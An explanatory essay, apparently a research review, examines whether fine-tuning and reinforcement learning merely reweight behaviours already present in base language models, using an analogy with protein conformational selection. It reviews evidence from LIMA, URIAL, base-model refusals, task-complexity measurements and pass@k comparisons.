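An invented example shows the size of these quantities. Suppose the starting model shows a behaviour in 0.1% of its responses, and the best policy shows it in 90%. The odds go from 1 to 999 against to 9 to 1 in favour, so they rise by a factor of 8,991. The reward gap that produces this is $\beta \ln 8{,}991$, or about $9.1\beta$. A ligand would have to be present at 8,990 times its dissociation constant to shift a protein by as much. The KL divergence is

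$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.001} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.999} \approx 5.9$$

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. This is about 8.5 bits.

A developer could get the same result without training. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chance that none of the $n$ draws shows the behaviour is $0.999^n$, which falls below 10% at $n = 2{,}302$. If the sampler breaks ties at random, its output matches the best policy almost exactly, including the mix of responses within the behaviour. Stopping at the first success would reduce the average to about 900 draws. When rewards take many values, best-of-$n$ only approximates the formula. Rejection sampling, which accepts each draw with a probability that depends on its reward and otherwise draws again, can still reproduce the formula exactly if rewards have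 an upper limit. Korbak and colleagues treat fine-tuning and filtering as two ways to approximate the same target.

This is the best theoretical case for the selection account. With enough computing power, anyone could obtain the ideal tuned model's responses by sampling from the starting model and using the reward model to decide which responses to discard. But the starting model is usually the SFT model, so the argument doesn't cover what SFT did to the base model.

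### Every tuned model is a reweighting

The argument is weaker than it looks, because any tuned model fits the formula for some reward. A language model chooses each token with a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model computes probabilities with exponentials, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every finite string of tokens has some probability. Any tuned policy $\pi$ is therefore a reweighting of its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, however different the two are. If the reward is defined as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the reweighting formula gives back $\pi$ exactly. This works even for a model that has learned a language absent from its pretraining text, so we can't conclude that training created nothing just because one policy is a reweighting of another.

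A probability above zero doesn't show that a behaviour was present in any useful sense. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives any particular 200-token answer a probability of about one in $10^{940}$. If that counted as presence, the network would already contain every short proof and poem, and pretraining itself would only be selection. Li and Liu avoid this problem by requiring a stated sampling budget. With a budget of 10,000 responses, a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of responses is present in the starting model, and the untrained network's 200-token answer is not. Developers also often exclude the least likely tokens at each step of generation, which makes some strings impossible to sample even though the softmax gives them a probability above zero.

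Proteins have very rare states too. The acetylcholine receptor on muscle cells is an ion channel that opens without any ligand for about 80 microseconds every 15 minutes, or about one part in 11 million of the time, according to a measurement that Einav and Phillips report. With enough acetylcholine, it is open about 95% of the time. The fraction of time it is open without ligand is uncertain. Einav and Phillips' own fit gives less than one in 10 billion, while another analysis of mutants gives about one in a million.

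A receptor constantly changes shape without any effort from the researcher. A language model has to generate a whole response for each sample, so an outcome with a probability of one in 11 million is much harder to find or use. However, researchers can calculate the exact probability of a particular response without waiting for it to appear. They can rarely do this for a behaviour, because it may include more responses than anyone could list.

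Once the reward is fixed, the formula predicts that two responses to the same prompt with equal scores should keep their original probability ratio. If the reward model scores "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" equally, ideal training leaves that ratio unchanged. A change would show that training had an effect the reward doesn't explain.

### Why a real network may miss the optimum

The formula adjusts each response to each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no setting of the weights that produces the best policy.

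Suppose two equally common prompts each produce some behaviour 0.1% of the time, and the reward for it is $9.1\beta$ on the first prompt and zero on the second. The best policy produces the behaviour 90% of the time on the first prompt and still 0.1% of the time on the second. If the network can only multiply the odds on both prompts by the same factor, the best factor is the square root of 8,991, or about 95, which gives 8.7% on each. The behaviour is then much too rare on the first prompt and 87 times as common as before on the second, where it isn't rewarded. Real networks can usually tell prompts apart better than this, but not perfectly.

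Many prompts never appear in training. The objective contains no reward or penalty for responses to them, so the formula doesn't predict how the model will respond. That depends on how training on other prompts changes the shared weights. Ligand binding has no good parallel, since a ligand that binds one protein has no direct effect on neighbouring proteins.

Training may also stop early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that RLHF approaches the Bayesian result as it converges. In practice, an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a set distance. If so, the $\beta$ in the developers' code is a poor guide to how strongly training has reweighted the responses.

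One regularity in real training fits the formula. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. Korbak and colleagues list this as something that their Bayesian view does not yet explain. In fact, the formula gives this relation whenever the starting model's scores follow a bell curve. With standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain in average reward is

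$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

This is weak evidence for ideal reweighting, though, because almost any smooth training run gives the same pattern near its start. There, the reward rises in proportion to the distance moved, and the KL divergence rises in proportion to the square of that distance.

### Small steps that add up

So far, the comparison holds only for population shift. The RLHF formula describes the end state but not the order of events, which distinguishes conformational selection from induced fit. A language model also has no counterpart to a molecule that changes shape while a ligand is nearby, because each response is sampled independently. Any counterpart to the two routes must be in how the model changes during training.

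On-policy training resembles conformational selection because the reward acts only on responses the model has already produced, so a behaviour that never appears can't be rewarded. SFT is closer to induced fit because contractors write the responses, and training pulls the model toward them whether or not it would have produced anything similar. A developer who uses SFT and then reinforcement learning combines the two. Proteins can also combine them. *Unified understanding of folding and binding mechanisms* (Arai, 2018) describes part of the protein c-Myb in which one end binds its partner by conformational selection and the other by induced fit.

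But each update changes the model that produces the responses. Suppose a good response needs ten features, each of which appears independently in 10% of the starting model's responses. All ten appear together once in 10 billion responses. If only the full set earns a reward, on-policy training will practically never produce a success. If each feature earns its own reward, training can begin at once, because 65% of responses have at least one feature. A reward of $4.4\beta$ per feature raises each feature's frequency from 10% to 90%, and the full set then appears in 35% of responses.

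At every step, training favoured responses that the current model readily produced, yet nobody would have found the final behaviour by sampling the starting model. The selection account can therefore be true of each update but false of the whole run. This is also why *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* emphasises dense rewards, which give credit for partial success.

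The KL divergence in this example is about 17.6 nats, three times as much as in the example that went from 0.1% to 90%. A strong penalty on divergence from the starting model would hold such a process back, but a limit on the size of each update would not, because many small updates can still add up to a large change. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, limits updates in this way, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes as a step-wise form of KL regularisation.

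The assumption that the features are independent is optimistic. Some features may rule each other out, and others may raise the reward only in combination, in which case the early steps would raise it little. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much reinforcement learning adds in practice.

### Four senses of "latent"

When researchers call a behaviour latent in the base model, they may mean that it appears often enough to find in a feasible number of samples. A behaviour with a probability of 0.1% is latent in this sense for anyone who can sample a few thousand responses. Such a behaviour is the closest counterpart to a shape that an unbound protein sometimes takes, and the simplest version of the selection account requires behaviours to be latent in this sense.

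Others say that a pretrained model already has a behaviour if some prompt brings it out. GPT-3 closed part of its gap with InstructGPT when its prompt contained worked examples, so by this definition it already had part of InstructGPT's behaviour. The definition needs some limit on the prompt, because a prompt that contains the whole answer and a request to copy it will bring out almost anything. Less of the behaviour can be attributed to the base model when the prompt supplies more of it.

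A base model may also have only the components of a behaviour. It might write good French and competent legal prose but almost never a French contract. The ten-feature response is an extreme case, since each feature is common but all ten almost never appear together. The selection account is right that the model already had the parts, but training still had to combine them. Whether the combination counts as new depends on how much it can do that the parts can't.

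Finally, a latent behaviour may be one that the model can reach with little added information, such as a handful of examples or a brief training run. A model can be close to a behaviour in this sense even if it never shows it. *Cooperativity and flexibility in enzyme evolution* (Pabis, Risso and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to give enzymes that break down penicillin an entirely new activity with a minimal redesign of the active site. Ten modern enzymes gained almost none of the new activity, while several reconstructed ancestors, two to three billion years old and more flexible, gained a substantial amount because they were already much closer to it.

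A small change to a model can produce a behaviour that the model did not already have. For example, a short training run can teach a model a password of ten random letters and digits, which contains only about 60 bits of information, even though the base model did not know the password. Fast learning supports the selection account only when the training data contain too little information to specify the behaviour by themselves.

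### Training is more like mutation than binding

A ligand leaves the protein's amino acid sequence unchanged, and the protein returns to its resting mix of shapes once the ligand is washed out. RLHF, by contrast, changes the network's weights, and the new behaviour remains when users talk to the tuned model, even though the reward is no longer present.

A prompt is a much better counterpart to a ligand. It changes the probabilities of different behaviours without changing the weights, and its effect ends when it is removed. A change in the weights is like a mutation, which alters the protein and therefore how it responds to every ligand. The reward corresponds to the test in directed evolution, where researchers mutate a protein, measure how well the variants perform a task, and mutate the best ones again.

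| Protein | If the reward is a ligand | If training is mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Conformation | Behaviour | Behaviour |
| Ligand | Reward | Prompt |
| Amino-acid sequence | No counterpart | Network weights |
| Test used to choose mutants | No counterpart | Reward |

The reweighting formula does not support one comparison over the other, because mutations change the odds between shapes in the same way as ligands. Einav and Phillips analysed acetylcholine receptors with a mutation in one or more of their five subunits. Each mutation shifted the energy balance toward the open shape by about 5 $k_BT$, which multiplies the odds of opening by about 150. Without any ligand, two mutations multiply the odds by about 22,000, more than the 8,991 in the invented example. Each mutation also reduced the amount of acetylcholine needed for a response to about a tenth. The corresponding effect in a tuned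 model would be a reduced need for prompting.

Measurements without any ligand can separate a change in the energy difference between a protein's two shapes from a change in how tightly it binds the ligand. Chure, Razo-Mejia and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive shifts in free energy couple mutations to their phenotypic consequences*, studied a bacterial protein that switches genes off. With no ligand present, the share of the protein that is active depends only on that energy difference, so a mutation that affects only ligand binding leaves the share unchanged. By analogy, tuning might change a model's default behaviour, its response to particular instructions, or both, and a test with a bare prompt would detect only the change in default behaviour.

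Biologists also apply a version of the selection account to mutation. Leo James and Dan Tawfik showed that a single antibody could recognise unrelated molecules because it took more than one shape. *Adventures on the Routes of Protein Evolution* (Jackson, Toth-Petroczy and colleagues, 2022) reports that James and Tawfik's binding measurements also fitted a model with an induced-fit step, so selection did not fully explain even this case. Tawfik later argued that evolution makes use of this variety in shape. A protein's usual shape does its main job, while rarer shapes may do other jobs badly. Mutations can then make a rare shape the dominant one.

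In a laboratory evolution experiment, researchers turned an enzyme that breaks down organophosphates, a class that includes many pesticides, into one that breaks down a different group of chemicals. Pabis and colleagues report that evolution made shapes the enzyme already took more common. Jackson and colleagues report that the original enzyme could break down the new chemicals slightly, and that early on it got better at this without a matching loss of its old activity. A tuned model that gained a behaviour this way would pass through a stage in which it showed both the old behaviour and the new one.

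Mutation can produce new protein shapes as well as enrich existing ones. In *Protein Dynamism and Evolvability* (2009), Nobuhiko Tokuriki and Tawfik proposed that a protein's flexibility helps it evolve new functions within its existing fold, and also entirely new folds. *Mechanisms of protein evolution* (2022) also describes new folds as a possible result of mutation and selection. The comparison with mutation therefore allows for fine-tuning that selects existing behaviours and fine-tuning that reshapes the model, whereas ligand binding, as modelled above, can only change the balance among shapes the protein already has.

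A designed enzyme shows how hard it can be to separate selection from reshaping. *How directed evolution reshapes energy landscapes in enzymes to boost catalysis* (Otten, Pádua and colleagues, 2020) examined an enzyme that had become 200 times more efficient over 17 rounds of mutation and screening. The enzyme switches between an active and an inactive shape, and the inactive share fell from about 25% to 5%. This increased the amount of active enzyme by a factor of only 1.27, so it explains very little of the improvement. Most of the rest came from changes within the active shape, where important parts had spent much of their time in useless positions.

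Those changes are also a population shift when viewed on a finer scale. So whether the enzyme mostly reweighted the states it already had depends on how finely we divide those states. The same is true of a language model. Training might make the model only slightly more likely to answer the question, while one particular way of answering goes from almost never used to almost always used.

Otten and colleagues also conclude that the active shape was new. The natural protein the designers started from showed only the inactive shape in its crystal structure, and the active one emerged after they introduced 11 mutations. I would treat this as suggestive, because the crystal structure could have missed a rare active shape. Low-temperature crystals of the final enzyme showed only its active shape, even though NMR showed that about 5% of it was inactive.

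The experiments did show that changes can depend on each other. One mutation made the original design only 1.5 times more active and another had no benefit alone, but together they made it 10 times more efficient. A researcher who tested each change separately would have missed most of the effect. The ten-feature calculation fails in this situation because the parts have little effect until they occur together.

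*Protein Conformational Space at the Edge of Allostery* contains a similar ambiguity. In its simulations, changing two amino acids in a heat-loving microbe's enzyme led the enzyme to take on inactive shapes typical of its relatives. The paper describes the mutations both as making these shapes accessible and as enriching rare states. Both descriptions can be right only if "accessible" means common enough to notice, which again requires stating how common that is.

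The comparison with mutation is also limited, because mutations are random and usually change one amino acid at a time, and the test only determines which variants survive. A training step uses the rewards to calculate which direction to change the weights, and may adjust all of them slightly. Training can therefore make coordinated changes that would take a protein many lucky mutations. This makes new internal structure easier to imagine in a network than in a protein, but it doesn't show that RLHF produces any.

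Kaczmarski, Mahawaththa and colleagues (2020), in *Altered conformational sampling along an evolutionary trajectory changes the catalytic activity*, compared the effects of a ligand and of mutations within a single family of proteins. They reconstructed the ancestors of a bacterial enzyme that probably evolved from a protein whose only function was to bind the amino acid arginine. Without arginine, the oldest ancestor was sometimes open and sometimes closed, but with plenty of arginine almost all of it was closed. The modern enzyme stays compact without arginine, largely because of mutations far from its active site. Evolution had therefore made the ligand's effect roughly permanent. Training might similarly make permanent what a good prompt brings out of a base model.

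Closing alone did not make these proteins enzymes, however. The oldest ancestor had no detectable activity of the modern kind. A later one shared 14 of the 15 amino acids in and around the modern active site, but one of them pointed the wrong way. This ancestor was about 6,000 times less efficient than the modern enzyme. Similarly, a base model with the right prompt could match a tuned model's format and tone but still lack one of its abilities.

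## Can a base model already behave like the tuned model?

Several research groups have tried to get assistant behaviour out of a base model with very little fine-tuning or none. Much of this work responds to what *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment, the later training that turns it into an assistant, mostly teaches it which formats to use with people.

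### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues used SFT alone to train LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen responses. They took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers then compared the new model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equally good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

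These percentages include ties, and the rival models came from different base models, so better pretraining could explain some of the results. The comparison with Alpaca 65B avoids the pretraining problem because Alpaca is the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Workers still tended to prefer LIMA. In a separate test on a smaller LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve response quality, as graded by ChatGPT.

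The strongest result concerns conversation. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no dialogues, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns when Zhou and colleagues chatted with it. After they added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, it failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are surely too few to teach a model conversation from scratch. Safety training on a similar scale achieved less. With 13 examples of how to turn down a harmful request, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

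### Prompts in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models one token at a time. They recorded the tuned model's response to a question. Then, at each position in the response, they gave the base model the question and the response up to that point, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen next.

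Lin and colleagues found that, across 1,000 prompts, the tuned model's token was also the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. They called positions outside the top three "shifted" and put their share at 5% to 7% in each of three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, although the 92.2% average would leave nearly 8%. Shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of a response. In a response about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" was the base model's top choice too.

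This high agreement on individual tokens doesn't show that the base model often responds like an assistant, because the base model always continued text that the tuned model had written. If the disagreements were evenly spread, a base model that picked its own top token each time would depart from the tuned response within about five tokens. A 200-token response would contain about 16 shifted tokens. If the base model gave each of them a probability of 1%, it would produce all 16 with a probability of $10^{-32}$, even with the rest of the response supplied. The behaviour itself is far more likely than that, because many other wordings would count as the same behaviour.

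Lin and colleagues' second experiment tested this more directly. They wrote a prompt called URIAL, with general instructions and three example questions and answers, 1,011 tokens in all. They put it in front of every question and left the base model's weights alone. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored them for safety. These are the averages:

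| Base model | No examples | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |

Two of the three base models thus beat their tuned versions, but the prompt supplied much of the style. Lin and colleagues modelled the prompt's example answers on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. With plainly written examples, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18. The base model could copy an assistant's style from three examples, but it needed examples written in that style. Lin and colleagues also say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

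Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, set the harder target of getting a base model to reproduce what its tuned version would say, as well as match its quality. They used 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA data. To compare two responses, they reduced each to a set of word stems and divided the number of stems the sets shared by the total number of distinct stems, so identical sets score 1. Two responses from Llama 2 Chat to the same question scored only 0.34 on average for the open-ended questions and 0.36 for the controversial ones, so those were the scores for the base model to match.

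With the best prompt, the untuned Llama 2 reached 0.33 and 0.31. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning captures the useful part of the base model's behaviour without extending it. They reason that if a prompt can consistently bring out a capacity, the model has it.

The prompt weakens that conclusion because it contained Llama 2 Chat's responses to similar questions and a summary of its response to the question being asked. Expanding a summary into a full answer doesn't show that the base model would have chosen the same content on its own. The scoring also favoured the base model, since Lake and colleagues used the similarity score of the closest of five base responses but the average score for pairs of tuned ones. They tested no model larger than 7B, and the questions didn't include reasoning tasks.

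### Refusals without safety training

Refusals are a better test than politeness because many researchers had assumed that refusals come only from fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their tuned versions refused 90%.

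The models may have learned some of these refusals from other chatbots' responses. Qwen's and Gemma's developers trained them after ChatGPT's responses had spread across the web. Commenters on the post also pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the next version, included instruction data and text from earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. A "base" model pretrained this way may already have had some assistant training.

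LLaMA 1 is the best evidence against this objection, because its web data came from before ChatGPT and it still refused about half of the requests. Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13%. When the prompt also introduced a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, but in many of its refusals it claimed that it didn't understand or didn't know how to help. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is a common sentence online, often from people who don't know the answer. Counting opening phrases doesn't distinguish this from a refusal on ethical grounds.

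### Measuring how much a model needs

A thousand training examples, a three-example prompt and a summary of the answer each add something to the base model, but these experiments provide no common scale for comparing how much. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring the amount in bits.

They define a task $T$ by its inputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring the outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, and the weights don't count towards its length, the complexity is

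$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the model. Writing $C(T_\delta)$ for the complexity without the model, the information that the model contains about the task is

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful tasks have a large $C(T_\delta)$ but a small $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what counts as small, so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

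No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs that worked and measured their length, which gives an upper bound on the shortest length. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain training examples and code that fine-tunes the model on them, and others contain extra weights to add to the network. Standard software libraries and computing time don't count toward the length.

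The programs use the model itself to compress the text they store. A passage to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so text to which the model already assigns a higher probability takes fewer bits. If the model gives each token of a 200-token example a probability of one half, the example takes 200 bits, or 25 bytes.

On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of problems with a minimal prompt. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to 72.2%. That is 545 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. At about 3 bits for each of the 1,319 test problems, the program is too small to store the answers. It is also far too small to hold a method for reading English and solving arithmetic problems, so nearly all of that ability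 must have been in the weights already.

Other tasks gave similar results. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow rules such as "use only lowercase", every model reached its maximum with a little over $10^7$ bits (1.25 megabytes), compared with the tens of terabytes used in pretraining.

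This is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than LIMA or URIAL, because it limits how much the adaptation could have taught. But it is evidence about what the weights contain, and a low complexity doesn't mean that the base model often produces the behaviour by itself, because a short program may run a whole course of fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also can't calculate $I(T_\delta; \theta)$, because nobody knows the length of the shortest program that could solve the problems without a model.

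### What post-training does to the cost

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they gave it. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6% with a program of about $5 \times 10^6$ bits, while SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, needed about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its plateau of 58.4%. After post-training, SmolLM3 could reach 82.8%, and programs longer than about $10^4$ bits barely changed either model's score. They argue that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

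The figure for SmolLM3 probably exaggerates the change. Three billion weights at 16 bits each is $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ bits, so the program at the plateau appears to contain a complete set of fine-tuned weights. A program could instead store the training examples and repeat the fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate the GSM8K data at $3 \times 10^7$ bits, so such a program might be less than a thousandth as long. They did try programs that trained on the full dataset, but with a different range of learning rates, which may be why none did as well. They stress that all their estimates are upper bounds, so shorter programs may exist. The Olmo3-7B figures imply a smaller but still large reduction, by a factor of about 500.

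Vergara-Browne and colleagues also caution that the post-training data for both models included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval. They say this could explain part of the effect, since a model needs less help with a kind of problem it has practised. To separate the effect of practice from the rest, they repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of logical inference, but the figures above all come from tasks whose training sets were in the post-training data.

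The study also provides little evidence about RLHF in particular, because it is hard to attribute the change to any one kind of training. Olmo3's post-training combined SFT with RLVR. Both models also went through an intermediate stage after their main pretraining, which for SmolLM3 added another 12.8 terabytes of text. If the pretrained checkpoints in this comparison come from before that stage, as they do in the paper's other experiments, some of the improvement came from that stage.

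### Does more fine-tuning keep helping?

If fine-tuning only teaches a format, its benefits should run out quickly. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that they don't. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

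$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, each doubling of the data would raise accuracy by about 15% of its current value. This growth has to stop before accuracy reaches 100%, but it continued over the range tested.

GPT-4o sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors fell sharply within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

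In another test, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the maths problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%. A judge may reward a model for sounding like an assistant even when its answer is wrong. This also casts doubt on the earlier evidence, because LIMA and URIAL both based their main results on judges' opinions of responses.

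Fine-tuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 65%, which may just be memorisation. On questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news, accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. A copy that was first trained on multi-step questions containing no new facts reached 55%.

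Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis claims less than the objection implies. A short program may bring a model to a high score even if the last few points need far more information, which is why their definition includes the target score. Olmo3-32B reaches 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of an image file. Even their longest programs didn't improve much on this, so they suggest that a perfect score might take considerably more information.

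This is a good answer to the claim that slow improvement refutes the hypothesis, but it doesn't establish what the extra examples do. They might teach the model new reasoning or help it use its existing reasoning more reliably, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. Their experiments used only SFT, so they don't measure RLHF's contribution either.

### A few opening tokens

Lin and colleagues found that base and tuned models differ most at the start of a response. If so, a few well-chosen opening tokens might be enough to change the rest of the response. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, using a Qwen3 model that its developers had already trained to reason at length before answering. Long reasoning helps with hard mathematics but can hurt on simple factual questions, where the model may reason its way to a wrong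 answer.

Mao and colleagues began the reasoning model's text with about three tokens from the start of a sister model's direct answer. The model then tended to answer directly. Its median response length fell from 1,128 tokens to 477, and its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 18.9% to 20.7%. The gain is small, and even three tokens may hint at the answer, though Mao and colleagues kept the opening short to avoid this.

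They then used reinforcement learning to make the change permanent. During training, some responses came from the model alone and others began with a supplied opening. If $\pi$ is the model's ordinary policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{TC}}$ is the same model with an opening supplied, the responses came from the mixture

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}} = \frac{\pi + \lambda\,\pi_{\mathrm{TC}}}{1+\lambda}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means more supplied openings. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and training made a response more likely if it beat the average for its question. This applied to the whole response, including the opening, so the model learned to begin that way unaided.

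Accuracy on SimpleQA rose to 28.3%, while the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, went from 80.5% to 81.5%. The trained model now answered factual questions immediately, then reasoned about whether to revise its answer. Mao and colleagues describe such behaviour as going beyond what the training data contained, but their evidence doesn't establish that. People often give an answer and then reconsider it, so pretraining text must contain many examples. The experiment also began with a heavily tuned model, so it provides little evidence about what its base model could do.

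### From available to trained

Prompting and short programs can show that a behaviour was available and how much help it needed, but not how training made it common. For example, suppose a model begins only one in a million responses with a certain three-token opening, but usually continues well after it. The good continuations are available all along, but ordinary on-policy training would almost never encounter them. Mao and colleagues' token-conditional training would supply the opening instead of relying on the model to produce it.

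The same gap exists for refusals. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, but its refusals were short and blunt. Those of Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, were long and moralising. Vicuna may have learned its refusals largely from those conversations, instead of just producing LLaMA's refusals more often. Similarly, galectin-3 can open without lactose but binds it mostly by induced fit.

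## Can reinforcement learning solve problems that the base model could not?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from RLVR, where a checker can test whether a model has solved a maths or coding problem. RLHF has no such test, because people can prefer one polite answer to another without either being the correct one.

RLHF and RLVR use much the same algorithms, and both are on-policy, so findings about how a model learns from its own responses should carry over to RLHF. However, an RLVR checker usually gives every wrong answer the same zero, while a reward model gives a slightly better response a slightly higher score. RLHF can therefore gradually improve a behaviour where RLVR would have nothing to learn from. But RLHF also usually includes a KL penalty, which some RLVR recipes weaken or drop. RLVR experiments are thus better evidence about what on-policy training can do than about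 how much a typical RLHF run changes the model.

### Why crossing curves suggest selection

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its problems. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts, and after training it solves six of them in half its attempts and never solves the other four.

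| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Training made the model six times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model could already solve all six problems with enough attempts. When researchers plot pass@k against $k$, the trained model's curve starts higher, but the base model's curve crosses it at larger $k$. This is what we would expect if training increased the frequency of correct answers that the base model could already produce.

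The selection account doesn't explain the four lost problems so easily. With an all-or-nothing reward, the ideal policy raises the odds of a correct answer on every problem, so its pass@k can't fall below the starting model's at any $k$. But a real network can lose problems, because training on some problems can make correct solutions to others rarer.

Researchers also need to check individual problems, because an average can hide gains that are outweighed by losses. If a model learned to solve two new problems during training but lost the ability to solve six old ones, the curves would still cross.

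### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known comparison of this kind. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that other groups had trained by RLVR without SFT. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark, even where a trained model had started nearly 30 points ahead. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

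If anything, the test conditions put the base models at a disadvantage. Yue and colleagues gave them no worked examples and used sampling settings that excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which ruled out some rare solutions.

They also tested SFT on solutions from a stronger model, and this did widen coverage. That makes the negative result for RLVR more convincing, because it shows that pass@k can detect wider coverage when it occurs.

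Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a similar crossing for Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, or from 20 to 19 of the 30 test problems. A difference of one problem is too small to show that coverage shrank, but none of the ten problems that the base model had failed became solvable. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result but warns against treating it as a general law.

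### Right answers by luck

A model that reasons badly can still give the right number, and this becomes more likely as $k$ grows. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems. If only one response in ten were a random guess, the figure would still be about 10%.

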